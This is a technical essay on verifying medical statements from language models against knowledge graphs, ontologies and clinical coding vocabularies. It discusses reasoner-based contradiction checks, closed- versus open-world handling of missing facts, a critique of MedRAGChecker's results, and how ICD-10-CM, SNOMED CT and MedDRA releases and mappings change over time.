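The path shows only that naproxen treats something that people with ulcers have. This is no reason to believe that naproxen heals ulcers, even though both facts on the path are true and one of its two relations is the same as the one in the claim.

The graph might also contain the direct relation "naproxen, causes, stomach ulcer". FAITH would choose this path because it is shorter, and its short length would raise the score. Only a low cosine similarity between the embeddings of "causes" and "treats" would then keep the score down. Zhou and colleagues take a negative score as a sign that a claim contradicts medical knowledge, but a score can be negative only if the average similarity is negative. Embeddings often place opposites close together, as CODER did with hypertension and hypotension, so a false claim that reverses a relation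 may get a positive score.

Path scores can also be too low. If the graph lacks a direct relation between a new drug and the disease it treats, the shortest path may be long, and a true claim will score badly. The scores are not reliable enough for approving claims without review, but they can help a reviewer decide which claims to read first, because a claim that connects unrelated concepts deserves attention.

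Later systems rely less on path length. In *DARE* (2026), a language model selects the triplets near a claim's terms that seem most relevant, and the search can continue from the concepts in those triplets. The system then labels the claim "supported" or "refuted". A language model has an advantage over a similarity score because it can tell that "causes" does not support "treats", but its judgement does not follow a fixed, repeatable rule. The system also has no label for claims it cannot check, so it has to label a claim supported or refuted even when the graph contains nothing relevant.

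*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) separates contradictions from missing support. The program checks each sentence of a hospital discharge summary against a graph built from the patient's own records, and grades it as strongly supported, weakly supported, unsupported or contradicted. If the records list aspirin 81 mg and the summary lists 325 mg, the sentence is contradicted. A sentence reporting an appendectomy that appears nowhere in the records is unsupported.

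On 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, the program found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the contradictions it flagged were real. A language model generated the errors for the test, and these may be easier or harder to find than errors a model makes by accident. As in the VeriSim test, having the patient's own record also makes the task easier. A hospital's records should mention any operation it performed, so a missing entry is more suspicious there than in a graph of medical knowledge.

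### Testing for contradictions with a logical reasoner

A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from a set of formal statements, called axioms. It can check a claim by adding it to an ontology and testing whether the result contains a contradiction, rather than by looking for evidence that the claim is true. This test is stricter than a similarity score, because a claim that produces a contradiction must be false if the axioms are true and the software has translated the claim correctly.

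Suppose an ontology has three axioms:

1. The influenza virus is a virus.
2. Amoxicillin, an antibiotic, kills only bacteria.
3. Viruses and bacteria are disjoint, meaning that nothing is both.

A model outputs the claim that amoxicillin kills the influenza virus. The reasoner adds this claim to the ontology. By axiom 2, anything that amoxicillin kills is a bacterium, so the influenza virus must be a bacterium. By axiom 1 it is also a virus, and by axiom 3 nothing can be both. The reasoner reports a contradiction and can list the axioms that produced it.

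Without axiom 3, the same claim would pass. The reasoner would conclude that the influenza virus is both a virus and a bacterium, and it would report no inconsistency. It treats classes as separate only if the axioms imply it, even when people take the difference for granted.

In *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024) proposed using such tests on a model's answers. Software would translate the answer into logic, test it against an ontology, and turn any contradiction back into English so that the model could revise its answer. In *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025) built a small prototype. Its ontology covers engines and their parts and declares that nothing can be both an oil engine and an electric engine. A simple statistical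 classifier matches each sentence to one of the statements the ontology can express, and a reasoner called HermiT tests that statement.

The researchers report results for four sentences. HermiT accepted the statements that pistons cause oil engines to fail and that motors cause electric engines to fail. It rejected the statements that a battery causes an oil engine to fail and that a battery does not cause an electric engine to fail. They supplied the corrected answers by hand, so the experiment does not show whether a language model would have made the corrections. Four sentences are also far too few to estimate how often the method works.

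In the battery example, the result depends on the exact wording of the axioms. The paper gives the axiom that batteries cause failure in "some" electric engine. In formal logic, this allows batteries to cause failure in oil engines too, even though the two kinds of engine are disjoint. To reject the claim that they do, the ontology would need a stronger axiom, such as "batteries cause failure only in electric engines". That axiom would be false, since a car with a petrol engine may not start if its battery is flat. A reasoner with a false axiom will consistently reject true statements that contradict it.

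### False statements that a consistency test cannot refute

Many false statements, such as the claim that naproxen causes measles, break no rule in the ontology. With the three axioms above, the reasoner would also accept the false claim that amoxicillin kills *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Amoxicillin targets the bacterial cell wall, which *Mycoplasma* lacks, but the axioms don't cover cell walls.

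In *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) give figures on how common such statements are. They altered definitions from three ontologies to make wrong options for multiple-choice questions, and used HermiT to sort the altered definitions by their logical relation to the originals. One original states that a grain boundary, where crystals meet in a metal, has exactly two crystals as members. Changing "two" to "one" contradicts the ontology. Changing "crystals" to "alloy crystals" produces a statement that the ontology neither contradicts nor supports. Changing "exactly two" to "some" produces a true but vague statement.

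The table leaves out altered statements that still followed from the ontology, such as the vague one. The last column is the share of the remaining statements that a consistency test would reject.

| Ontology | Classes | Disjointness declarations | Contradicted | Neither contradicted nor implied | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza (a teaching example) | 85 | 77 | 43.5% | 20.2% | 68% |
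| PMDco (materials science) | 1,071 | 15 | 1.2% | 61.4% | 2% |
| Disease Ontology | 9,969 | 26 | 1.9% | 45.7% | 4% |

The method works well on the pizza ontology, where many classes are declared disjoint, but on the two scientific ontologies it would miss nearly all of the unsupported statements. Contradictions are rare even though the researchers' program gave them priority when it chose the wrong options.

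Tests on text from language models gave similar results. In *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two models write definitions for terms in the Disease Ontology and in Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy. Software extracted the relations from each definition and checked that their terms existed, and a reasoner then tested the relations against the ontology. The reasoner rejected 0% to 3% of the Uberon terms and none of the Disease Ontology terms, but only 26 of the 11,454 terms in the Disease Ontology are involved in strong constraints such as disjointness.

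These low rates do not mean that nearly all the definitions were correct. One test used 973 Uberon terms, chosen because strong constraints applied to them. When a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B wrote the definitions and extracted the relations, only 21% of the relations matched those that Uberon's curators had recorded, though some of the others may have been true but unrecorded. The reasoner still rejected only 28 of the 950 terms that eventually passed the existence check.

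Speed is another obstacle. Feng and colleagues could not get HermiT to finish their task even with 400 GB of memory, so they switched to ELK, a faster reasoner that supports less of the logic and can therefore miss some contradictions. Vaidya and colleagues ran HermiT on the Disease Ontology but skipped any definition whose test took longer than 180 seconds.

A developer can reduce the number of misses by having the software run two tests. It marks a claim "right" if the claim follows from the axioms and "wrong" if the claim contradicts them, and it abstains in every other case. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti's prototype checks only for contradictions and counts every consistent answer as validated, so it accepts false statements that no axiom forbids. Alber and colleagues chose the opposite policy, and their screen flags true statements that are missing from the graph.

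Some developers use formal logic only for the parts of a task that suit it. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe a system that helps experts write damage reports on medical devices. Formal rules decide whether the expert has entered enough consistent information for the model to begin writing. The system checks the finished text by comparing dates, identifiers and numbers directly with the source and using embeddings to compare free text. It does not use a reasoner for this step because ordinary language is too varied to translate reliably into logic. The system detected more than 83% of the hallucinations in structured items such as dates and identifiers, and 72% of the invented statements in free text.

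## What happens when the vocabulary lacks the term or fact

Suppose a model writes that naproxen can cause ringing in the ears, which is true, but the knowledge graph has no entry connecting the two. The software can treat the missing entry as evidence against the claim or as no evidence at all. The right choice depends on whether the graph is complete for that kind of fact.

### When a missing entry means "false"

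Under the closed-world assumption, a statement is false if the source neither contains nor implies it, whereas under the open-world assumption it is unknown. Alber and colleagues' screen for poisoned models relies on the closed-world assumption. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) bases its closed-world rule on Raymond Reiter's 1978 paper about databases.

A list of valid billing codes is closed, meaning that any code not on it is invalid. CMS, the agency that runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, applies this rule to hospital bills using software called the Medicare Code Editor. According to CMS documentation for the 2015 fiscal year, the software compares each diagnosis and procedure code with an internal table and assumes that a code with no match is invalid. The ICD-10 version of the manual, *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* (2022), still puts this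 check first.

A graph of drug side effects is open because no committee decides which side effects a drug has, and doctors continue to discover new ones after it goes on sale. A missing entry may mean that the drug doesn't cause the effect, that nobody has noticed the effect yet, or that the graph's compilers left it out.

Many sources are complete for only some relations. For example, a hospital's records may include every operation performed there but not every painkiller its patients buy at a supermarket. Under the local closed-world assumption, a developer declares which relations are complete, and the software treats a missing fact as false only for those relations.

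Even a complete list can be too narrow for the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing entry as evidence only when S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is everything the question asks about and S(E) is everything the source covers completely. One of its tests uses American drug labels. Showing that the "Warnings and Precautions" section lacks a warning requires checking the full section. A warning missing from one numbered subsection, or from the short "Highlights" at the top of the label, may still appear in the full section.

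The choice of assumption also matters for claims with several conditions. *When Verification Fails* (2026) defines a closed-world check as one that accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every condition, and an open-world check as one that rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. For example, if the claim is that a drug relieves back pain in children and the source mentions only adults, the closed-world check rejects the claim and the open-world check does not. In the paper's tests, language models consistently accepted too many claims whose conditions could not all hold.

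Programs that score paths through a knowledge graph often fail to distinguish missing facts from false ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that in an open world, where the graph may omit true facts, the lack of a path is not evidence that a claim is false, yet people routinely treat low path scores as such evidence.

### Missing terms and missing relations

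A graph can lack a term, as MedDRA lacked "food noise". It can also contain both terms in a claim but lack the relation between them, as the UMLS does with appendicitis and appendectomy.

A missing term is usually easier to handle than a missing relation. The linker finds no good match, so the software can record that it did not check the claim. The risk is that the linker picks the nearest term anyway. When only the relation is missing from the knowledge base, the linker matches both terms but the search returns nothing, just as it does when the claim is false. A program that abstains only when linking fails will therefore still flag true claims whose relations are missing.

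A graph's coverage of individual terms can differ widely from its coverage of pairs of terms. In the tests described in *MedRAGChecker*, one graph contained on average 86% of the individual terms in the claims, but both terms in only 63% of the pairs. If terms had been missing independently, the graph would have contained both in about 74% of pairs (0.86² = 0.74).

Coverage also depends on whether a developer counts every use of a term or each distinct term once. In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) matched hospital prescriptions to a standard drug database. After removing entries such as diluents, they matched 91.1% of the prescriptions but only 47.9% of the distinct drug names. The unmatched names were therefore mostly ones that doctors rarely entered, so the percentage of prescriptions matched doesn't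 show how many names are missing.

### MedRAGChecker with two graphs

*MedRAGChecker* is the most direct attempt to measure how gaps in a knowledge graph affect checking. The program checks medical answers that a language model wrote using retrieved research abstracts and other passages.

1. A small language model splits the answer into claims.
2. Three other small models judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Their weighted vote gives a text score, the probability that the passages support the claim. GPT-4.1 supplied the training examples for this step and for the splitting.
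3. The software links the claim's terms to a knowledge graph and calculates a graph score from 0 to 1 for how plausible the relation is.
4. It combines the two scores. If it cannot link the claim to the graph, it uses the text score alone.

The researchers ran this pipeline on four sets of medical questions with two graphs. DRKG, built to help find new uses for existing drugs, has about 97,000 entities and covered 62.7% of the term pairs in the claims. BioPortal, an online collection of ontologies that includes SNOMED CT and RxNorm, covered 94.2%.

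The paper defines the hallucination rate as the share of claims that the checker labels as contradicted. It was 29.2% with the text score alone, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. Because the rate is based on the checker's verdicts, adding a graph can change it even if the answers contain the same number of errors. The paper argues that the rate was nine points higher with DRKG than with BioPortal because gaps in DRKG's coverage produced false contradictions.

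To limit such damage, the researchers added a gating rule. The graph score counts only if it is below 0.3 while the text score is above 0.7, meaning that the passages seem to support the claim and the graph does not. This happened for 12.3% of the claims linked to a graph. In those cases the program calculates:

combined score = σ(β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score))

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), σ is its inverse, and β is the weight of the text score. The paper's example is the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, which has a text score of 0.93 and a graph score of 0.05. The paper reports a combined score of 0.18, so the program rejects the claim. But that result requires a β of about 0.26, and the recommended value is 0.7. With β at 0.7, the combined score is 0.72, which is above the recommended cutoff of 0.5, so the false claim passes.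 The recommended settings also rescale graph scores, but the rescaled score would have to be below about 0.0024 for the program to reject the claim.

The gating rule also cannot distinguish a contradiction from a missing relation. With BioPortal, a pair of terms scores 0.9 if one appears among the other's recorded properties, 0.8 if a link between ontologies connects them, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they share broader concepts. A low score means that BioPortal records no close connection, but the rule treats it as a conflict. The rule thus makes the closed-world assumption again, but only for claims that the text strongly supports.

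### Did coverage cause the difference?

The published figures give several reasons to doubt that coverage explains the nine-point difference. The rates of 29.2% and 34.2% match averages over four answering models, including PMC-LLaMA 13B, which the researchers say they excluded from the main comparison because their software extracted so few claims from its answers. The table below shows the hallucination rates for the other three models. The last column gives averages calculated from the published figures.

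| Check | Med-Qwen2 7B | Med42 Llama3 8B | Meditron3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20.7% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| Text and DRKG | 10.4% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 21.1% |
| Text and BioPortal, no gating | 20.8% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Text and BioPortal, with gating | 9.1% | 22.4% | 13.5% | 15.0% |

Without gating, BioPortal and DRKG give almost the same average. The researchers used gating only with BioPortal, because nearly all of DRKG's scores were below the threshold and the rule would have applied almost everywhere. The main comparison therefore changes both the graph and the gating rule.

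DRKG also had opposite effects on different models. It halved the rate for Med-Qwen2 and nearly doubled it for Meditron3. It covered about the same share of pairs for both, 56% and 57%, so something other than the amount of coverage must explain the difference.

The software also linked claims to the graphs differently, comparing only spellings for DRKG but adding synonyms and SapBERT embeddings for BioPortal. It scored DRKG's relations with embeddings trained on that graph, and BioPortal's with the lookups described above. Annotators reviewed 100 claims linked to DRKG and found that only 78% of the subjects and 76% of the objects were linked correctly. Some of the false contradictions may therefore be linking errors. Missing terms alone could not have caused them, because a claim that the software cannot link keeps its text score.

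The study with human annotators is also hard to interpret. It covered 86 claims whose verdict changed between "supported" and "not supported" when the software added the graph. The annotators agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. An annotator can agree with at most one of two opposite verdicts, so these figures should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 133%, so at least one of them must measure something else.

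The annotators also had to judge each claim only from the retrieved passages. If a passage wrongly supported the aspirin claim and the graph correctly counted against it, an annotator who followed this rule would have judged the claim to be supported. The study therefore cannot show whether the graph made the verdicts more medically accurate.

### Showing a model part of a list

Du and colleagues ran a cleaner test of incompleteness by using one graph and changing only how much of it they showed a language model. The graph, PrimeKG, records relations among drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms. They asked the model 720 yes-or-no questions about whether a relation held, such as whether a drug has a particular side effect. They gave the model at most 12 relations from the graph in one condition and the complete list in the other.

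| Measure | At most 12 relations | Complete list |
|---|---|---|
| True relations that the model accepted (sensitivity) | 0.483 | 0.911 |
| False relations that the model rejected (specificity) | 0.953 | 0.914 |

With the short list, the model rejected more than half of the true relations. The median drug in PrimeKG has 43 recorded side effects, and the longest list has 338, so a list of 12 left out the relevant side effect for 78% of the true side-effect relations. The model apparently treated a side effect missing from the list as one the drug did not have. For side effects, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was lower with the short list (0.642) than when the model answered from memory (0.725).

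Half the questions in a test like this have the answer "no", but far fewer than half of a good model's claims are false. Suppose a checker with the same sensitivity and specificity examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false.

| List | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 relations | 48 of 50 | 491 of 950 | 9% |
| Complete list | 46 of 50 | 85 of 950 | 35% |

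The short list catches two more errors and raises about 400 more false alarms. Flagging claims at random would be right 5% of the time, so a reviewer checking the short list's 539 flags would find errors only slightly more often than in a random sample. Even with complete lists, about two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

Warning the model that the list might be incomplete raised balanced accuracy by 0.142 for one of the three kinds of question but did not help with the other two. A developer who limits the number of retrieved facts to save space should therefore retrieve either the entry for the exact pair in the claim or the whole list for that relation.

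A model can make the same mistake when it searches the graph itself. In a separate experiment, a model sent its own queries to PrimeKG. It recognised only 34% of the true relations that ran through one intermediate concept, often because it treated a failed search as evidence that no relation existed.

A complete list can still contain errors, and the test could not detect them because its answer key also came from PrimeKG. When the researchers compared PrimeKG with prescriptions from about 184,000 hospital admissions, they found that it lists fondaparinux as unsuitable for patients with heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that condition. The language model relied on relations that the prescription data contradicted about as readily as on relations that the data supported.

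### Filling the gaps from text

A developer can fill gaps in a graph by having a program propose the missing facts and accept only those that a passage of text supports. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested whether this separates true facts from false ones. They used questions about Freebase, a general-knowledge graph, and deleted 20% or 40% of the facts needed to answer them, so that they could tell when a proposed fact was correct. Their program looked for support in the Wikipedia articles on 6,040 subjects.

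When 40% of the facts were deleted, 24.4% of the proposals that the program rejected were correct on one set of questions and 50.2% on another. Longer searches would not have found support for most of these correct proposals, because across all the settings with deleted facts, 76% to 96% of them had no supporting passage anywhere in the articles. Kang and colleagues explain that many facts in a database never appear together in a single passage, for example because an article spreads them over several paragraphs.

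Textual support was still useful. Of the proposals that the program accepted, 15.2% and 21.4% exactly matched a deleted fact, compared with 2.6% and 13.5% for a method that accepted everything. These percentages cannot be compared with those for rejected proposals, because a rejected proposal also counted as correct if it matched a fact still in the graph.

In medicine, a smaller share of true facts may lack supporting text, because a drug's label often lists its side effects in one place. A checker can search text when its graph has no entry for a claim, but finding no support there does not show that the claim is false, just as the missing entry does not.

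### The costs of abstention

The obvious remedy is to abstain when an incomplete source has no relevant entry. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the linker makes no mistakes. The graph contains 80% of the true relations and contradicts 30% of the false claims.

| Treatment of unlisted claims | Errors flagged | False alarms | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call them false | 50 | 190 | 0 |
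| Abstain | 15 | 0 | 225 |

Both policies single out the same 240 claims. Abstention separates the 15 that the graph refutes from the 225 that it cannot settle, which helps a reviewer decide where to start. But 35 of the 50 errors are among those 225 claims. If the software passes them to the user without comment, 70% of the errors get through. If staff review them, the saving in work is small. Still, about 16% of them are wrong, compared with 5% of all claims, so reviewing them should find more errors than reviewing a random sample of the same size.

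In Kang and colleagues' experiments, abstaining had no detectable effect on how many questions the program answered correctly, because it could usually reach the answer without the doubtful fact. This result is less reassuring for checks on medical text, where an unchecked claim stays in the document and every claim may matter to the patient.

Abstentions are also more common for rare drugs and diseases, which graphs cover least well. Soroush and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much worse on a full list of diagnosis codes than on common ones, so a check may be missing where errors are most likely. An evaluation that reports accuracy only for the claims it could check hides this problem. FAITH's scores do too, because they leave out claims that FAITH cannot link. Developers should also report the share of claims checked, ideally separately for common and rare terms.

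Software can also abstain too often, by treating a complete source as if it had gaps. Belardinelli and colleagues tested this by giving six language models short sets of facts and rules and telling them which relations were complete. If a fact was missing from a complete relation, the right answer was "false". DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that answer 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 57%, and both often answered "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick answered almost every question correctly, so the task was solvable. When the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, Llama 4 Scout asked needlessly in 46% of the cases it should have denied. The other models except Maverick did so in 21% to 39%.

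Min and colleagues found that models often made the opposite error, answering "no" when the evidence was incomplete. When the wording only implied that a list was partial, three models correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time under the four main prompts. Telling Qwen3.5 9B to abstain when in doubt cut unjustified "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% of cases with incomplete evidence, but raised needless "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6% of cases with complete evidence.

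Language models are therefore unreliable judges of whether a source is complete. Instead, a developer can record whether the source is complete for each relation when setting up the check, and let a fixed rule choose between "wrong" and "cannot be checked". For example, the rule could reject an unlisted billing code but abstain on an unlisted side effect. Someone who knows how the maintainers compiled the source has to make these records, and a mistake in one will affect every claim that uses the relation.

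## How vocabularies change and how they are mapped to one another

A rule such as "reject any unlisted billing code" works only if the software has the right release of the list. American hospitals could use the diagnosis code Z68.1 for an adult with a body mass index of 19.9 or less until 30 September 2026, but the same code was wrong for a patient discharged on 1 October. Maintainers make thousands of changes a year, and any of them can cause a false alarm or a missed error.

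### What changes between releases

Additions are the simplest change. ACDIS reports that ICD-10-CM gained separate codes for plantar fasciitis, a common cause of heel pain, in October 2026. A checker with an older copy would treat M67.A01, the code for the right foot, as invented. A new code can also make an older answer too vague. In *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)*, Brian Murphy describes the new heart codes, including one for the rhythm disorder Brugada syndrome, as part of a shift away from broad "other" diagnoses.

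Maintainers also retire concepts. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists "End-stage renal disease" among the concepts it retired as outdated. The identifier stays in the files with an inactive status, so a search that ignores status still finds it.

Renaming mostly affects label checks. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports a review of more than 100 concepts for conditions caused by ethanol. Their fully specified names now contain the word "ethanol", while the preferred everyday term is "alcohol". If a model writes an old fully specified name next to the right identifier, a check that accepts only the current one will wrongly report an error.

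Sometimes a name moves from one concept to another. "Unexpanded lung" used to be a synonym of perinatal atelectasis, a collapsed lung around the time of birth. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT January 2026 International Edition* (2026) moved it to the general concept of atelectasis. A linker that still uses the December release could map "unexpanded lung" in an adult's record to perinatal atelectasis.

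Moves within the hierarchy are harder to notice because codes and names stay the same. In the same January release, the value "impaired" became a kind of "abnormal", so findings about impaired function gained new parents. Software that collects abnormal findings by following "is a" links may return concepts it would have left out a month earlier.

A code can also keep its number and change its meaning. Before October 2024, Z68.54 covered every child whose BMI was at or above the 95th percentile for age. According to AAPC, an association of medical coders, the 2025 definition covers only BMIs from the 95th percentile to less than 120% of it. If a model gives Z68.54 to a child at 130% of the 95th percentile, the code exists and is current, but it is wrong. Asking the model to include the label may expose the error, because a model that learned the old definition will probably write the old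 label.

SNOMED CT had a similar case in January 2026. The definition of the imaging procedure "Angiography using contrast" had given its site as an artery. SNOMED International changed the site to blood vessels in general and created a separate concept for arteries. A reasoner using the older release would conclude from this code that a patient had an artery examined, but one using the newer release would not.

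The file format also changes. SNOMED International used to attach a "concept non-current" marker to the names of retired concepts. It switched off more than 374,000 of these markers in early 2026 and plans to delete them in January 2027. A program that identifies retired concepts only by this marker will start to accept those concepts, although SNOMED International expects no effect on existing systems. In July 2026 the maximum length of a name also rose from 255 to 4,096 characters, so software that cuts names off at 255 characters may later report false label mismatches.

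### How many changes a year

HIA, a medical coding company, lists 190 new codes, 30 deletions and 4 revised titles in ICD-10-CM for October 2026, compared with 487, 28 and 38 a year earlier. SNOMED International's monthly release notes describe individual projects and give no overall total, but they include counts of changes to the map from SNOMED CT findings, events and situations to ICD-10. RegIntelHub, a newsletter on drug regulation, reports that the MSSO approved 1,042 of the 1,380 change requests for MedDRA version 29.0 of March 2026.

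| Vocabulary | Changes counted | Approximate annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10-CM | 777 in two yearly updates | 340 codes added, 29 deleted, 21 retitled |
| SNOMED CT, concepts mapped to ICD-10 | 940 in the releases of January, June and July 2026 | 1,500 added, 1,100 map entries updated, 1,200 retired |
| MedDRA | 1,042 approved requests in one of two yearly releases | 2,100 approved requests |

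The rows count different things, so the table does not show which vocabulary changes fastest. The SNOMED CT rate is rough because retirements ranged from 54 in July to 175 in June. The MedDRA rate assumes that the September release is as large as the March one. MedDRA's upper structure was mostly stable in version 29.0, which added one high level term and merged another. But 255 changes to preferred terms affected the standardised queries, which are ready-made groups of terms for finding reports about a medical problem.

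Counting the codes added and retired can also miss changes in the rules for using them. The April 2026 update to ICD-10-CM neither added nor retired any diagnosis codes. In *The ICD-10 Update that's Easily Underestimated*, Leigh Poland argues that it still changed how coders should choose between codes, by leaving more to clinical judgement.

No reliable figure exists for how often a new release makes a model's correct output wrong. The counts above can't be used to estimate this because they weight rare and common codes equally. Of the 190 new ICD-10-CM codes, 50 concern either pregnancies in which one twin has vanished or poisoning by a group of solvents. The deletion of Z68.1 may well affect more records than all of these. A hospital can estimate the effect on its own records by comparing its most frequent codes with the lists of deleted and revised codes. Physicians Practice (2026), a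 trade magazine, recommends doing this before each October.

### Three dates that may not match

A check involves the dates of the model's training data, the installed vocabulary and the document. If these dates differ, the codes may differ too. For example, ICD-10-CM now divides the range that Z68.1 used to cover between two codes.

| Patient's BMI | Discharged 30 September 2026 | Discharged 1 October 2026 |
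|---|---|---|
| 18.0 | Z68.1 | Z68.18 |
| 19.0 | Z68.1 | Z68.19 |

A model trained before the change was trained on years of text with Z68.1 and little or none with its successors, so it may keep writing the old code. A checker with the new list should flag Z68.1 in a document from November 2026, but it raises a false alarm if the document is from August, when the code was still correct. A checker with the old list wrongly accepts Z68.1 in the November document.

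Searching the new files for the code may not be enough. HCC Buddy's *Z68.1*, a page on a coding reference site, reports that Z68.1 remains in the official file as a heading that hospitals cannot bill. A search would still find it, and only its billing status shows that it is no longer acceptable.

Delays in installing a new release are common enough that regulators plan for them. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) made the new codes effective on 1 October but set the implementation date as 5 October. CMS explains that it releases the installation instructions after the software file, and that this has delayed contractors' updates. It now requires one of its claims systems to be able to load the codes separately.

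Two countries can also have different current versions of SNOMED CT on the same day. The National Library of Medicine (NLM, 2026) based its March American edition on the January international release, when the concept of end-stage renal disease was still active. According to NCTS's *SNOMED CT-AU 31 July 2026 release note* (2026), the Australian edition is based on the July international release, by which time the concept was inactive. On 1 August 2026, a checker using the March American edition would have accepted the concept, while one using the July Australian edition would have found it retired.

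Older records can use a different vocabulary. The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 on 1 October 2015, so a valid diagnosis code from 2014 may look invented to a checker that has only ICD-10-CM. Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records*, found that a set of intensive care records contained valid ICD-9 codes without their decimal points. Standard searches for heart failure and related conditions missed these codes, and some diagnoses appeared to have no patients. The researchers also warn of an "era gap" when software compares old records with current medical statistics, because diagnostic criteria and disease rates change too.

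### Choosing the release and following retired concepts

The first remedy is to store the vocabulary's version with every code and verdict. The Australian terminology service, NCTS, supplies an exact identifier for each version of SNOMED CT-AU, which combines the edition's number with the release date. Without a recorded version, a reviewer cannot tell whether a code was wrong when the model wrote it or became wrong later.

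The second is to keep old releases and choose one by the document's date, as Hölter and colleagues' billing program does. CMS publishes each set of ICD-10-CM files with the dates on which it applies. The software has to use the right date from the record. For a hospital stay this is the discharge date, so a patient admitted on 28 September 2026 and discharged on 2 October needs the new codes. Drug safety software already keeps many releases; Veeva's, for example, supports 20 versions of MedDRA, from 19.1 to 29.0. Companies and regulators that exchange reports also have to agree on when to switch, as the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) advises.

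The right version to check against depends on the claim as well as the document's date. A checker should judge a billing code in a 2019 record by the 2019 list. If a model uses the same record to advise the patient today, the checker should compare that advice with current drug information.

The third remedy is to follow the links that maintainers attach to retired concepts. SNOMED International's 2026 releases contain three different situations:

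- *One replacement.* End-stage renal disease, concept 46177005, has a link to "Chronic kidney disease stage 5", concept 433146000. Software can follow the link and treat an old and a new record as referring to the same concept.
- *Several possible replacements.* "Gender identity disorder" has links to "Gender dysphoria" and "Gender incongruence", or to more specific concepts below them. The old code does not contain enough information to choose, so the software needs the patient's record or a person's decision.
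- *No replacement.* SNOMED International retired 23 concepts for patients awaiting a procedure, because it considers them administrative. A patient can still be waiting for an operation, so the software should abstain and not call the statement false.

MedDRA MSSO's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) lists the lowest level terms that became current or non-current in that release, so a developer can see which stored codes to review first.

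When software follows a link from a code to its replacement, it should also keep the original code. The developer can then repeat the conversion if a later release corrects the replacement or a reviewer disagrees with it.

### Maps between vocabularies

A checker needs a map, a list of corresponding codes, when the source and the model's output use different vocabularies. For example, a hospital may record a diagnosis in SNOMED CT, while the model has to write an ICD-10 code for statistics or a MedDRA term for a safety report.

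SNOMED International's map goes only from SNOMED CT to ICD-10. It targets the World Health Organization's 2016 version of ICD-10, so it does not include codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version.

Few vocabularies divide medicine in the same way, so many matches are inexact. Several detailed concepts may share one broad code, or one broad concept may correspond to several narrower codes. AutoICD API, a vendor of coding software, lists at least three SNOMED CT concepts under Z68.1, including "Body mass index less than 20" and "Body mass index less than 16.5". A round trip through this code can change the meaning:

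1. The patient's record contains "Body mass index less than 16.5".
2. The software converts it to Z68.1, which means a BMI of 19.9 or less.
3. To compare the result with another SNOMED CT record, the software converts Z68.1 back. The closest name is "Body mass index less than 20".

Neither conversion is a mistake, but the converted record no longer shows how thin the patient was. A check against that record will accept a model's summary that wrongly gives the patient's BMI as 19, and will find no support for the BMI in a summary that correctly says it is below 16.5.

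The October 2026 update removed part of this problem and created another. "Less than 16.5" now fits Z68.18, which has a narrower range than the old code. But "less than 20" fits both Z68.18 and Z68.19, so choosing the right code requires the patient's actual BMI.

A map is safer to use if each entry records whether the target is equivalent to the source term, broader or narrower. If a term for a BMI below 16.5 is mapped to a broader term for a BMI below 20, a checker can infer the broader term from the narrower one, but not the narrower from the broader. Negative statements reverse the direction, so a BMI that is not below 20 cannot be below 16.5, but one that is not below 16.5 may still be below 20.

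Maps also have to connect vocabularies whose maintainers make different decisions. SNOMED International retired "Gender identity disorder" in June 2026 because it considers the term outdated. In October, ICD-10-CM added F64.A, "Gender identity disorder, in remission". A map between current releases has to pair the new American code with a SNOMED CT concept that has a different name and possibly a different scope.

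SNOMED International publishes its map between SNOMED CT and MedDRA once a year, less often than either vocabulary changes. SNOMED International's *Traceability matrix* (2026) compares the 2025 and 2026 versions and shows that, in the direction from MedDRA to SNOMED CT, 99 entries were new or updated and 19 became inactive. An entry may change because someone corrected a mistake or because one of the vocabularies changed, so these figures are not error rates.

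No reliable general rate exists for how often matches in the maps from SNOMED CT to ICD-10 and MedDRA are wrong or lose meaning. The release notes give the number of entries but not how often they preserve the meaning. A developer who depends on a map should have clinicians judge a sample of its entries, chosen according to how often the codes occur in the records. The clinicians should count broader and narrower matches separately from wrong ones.

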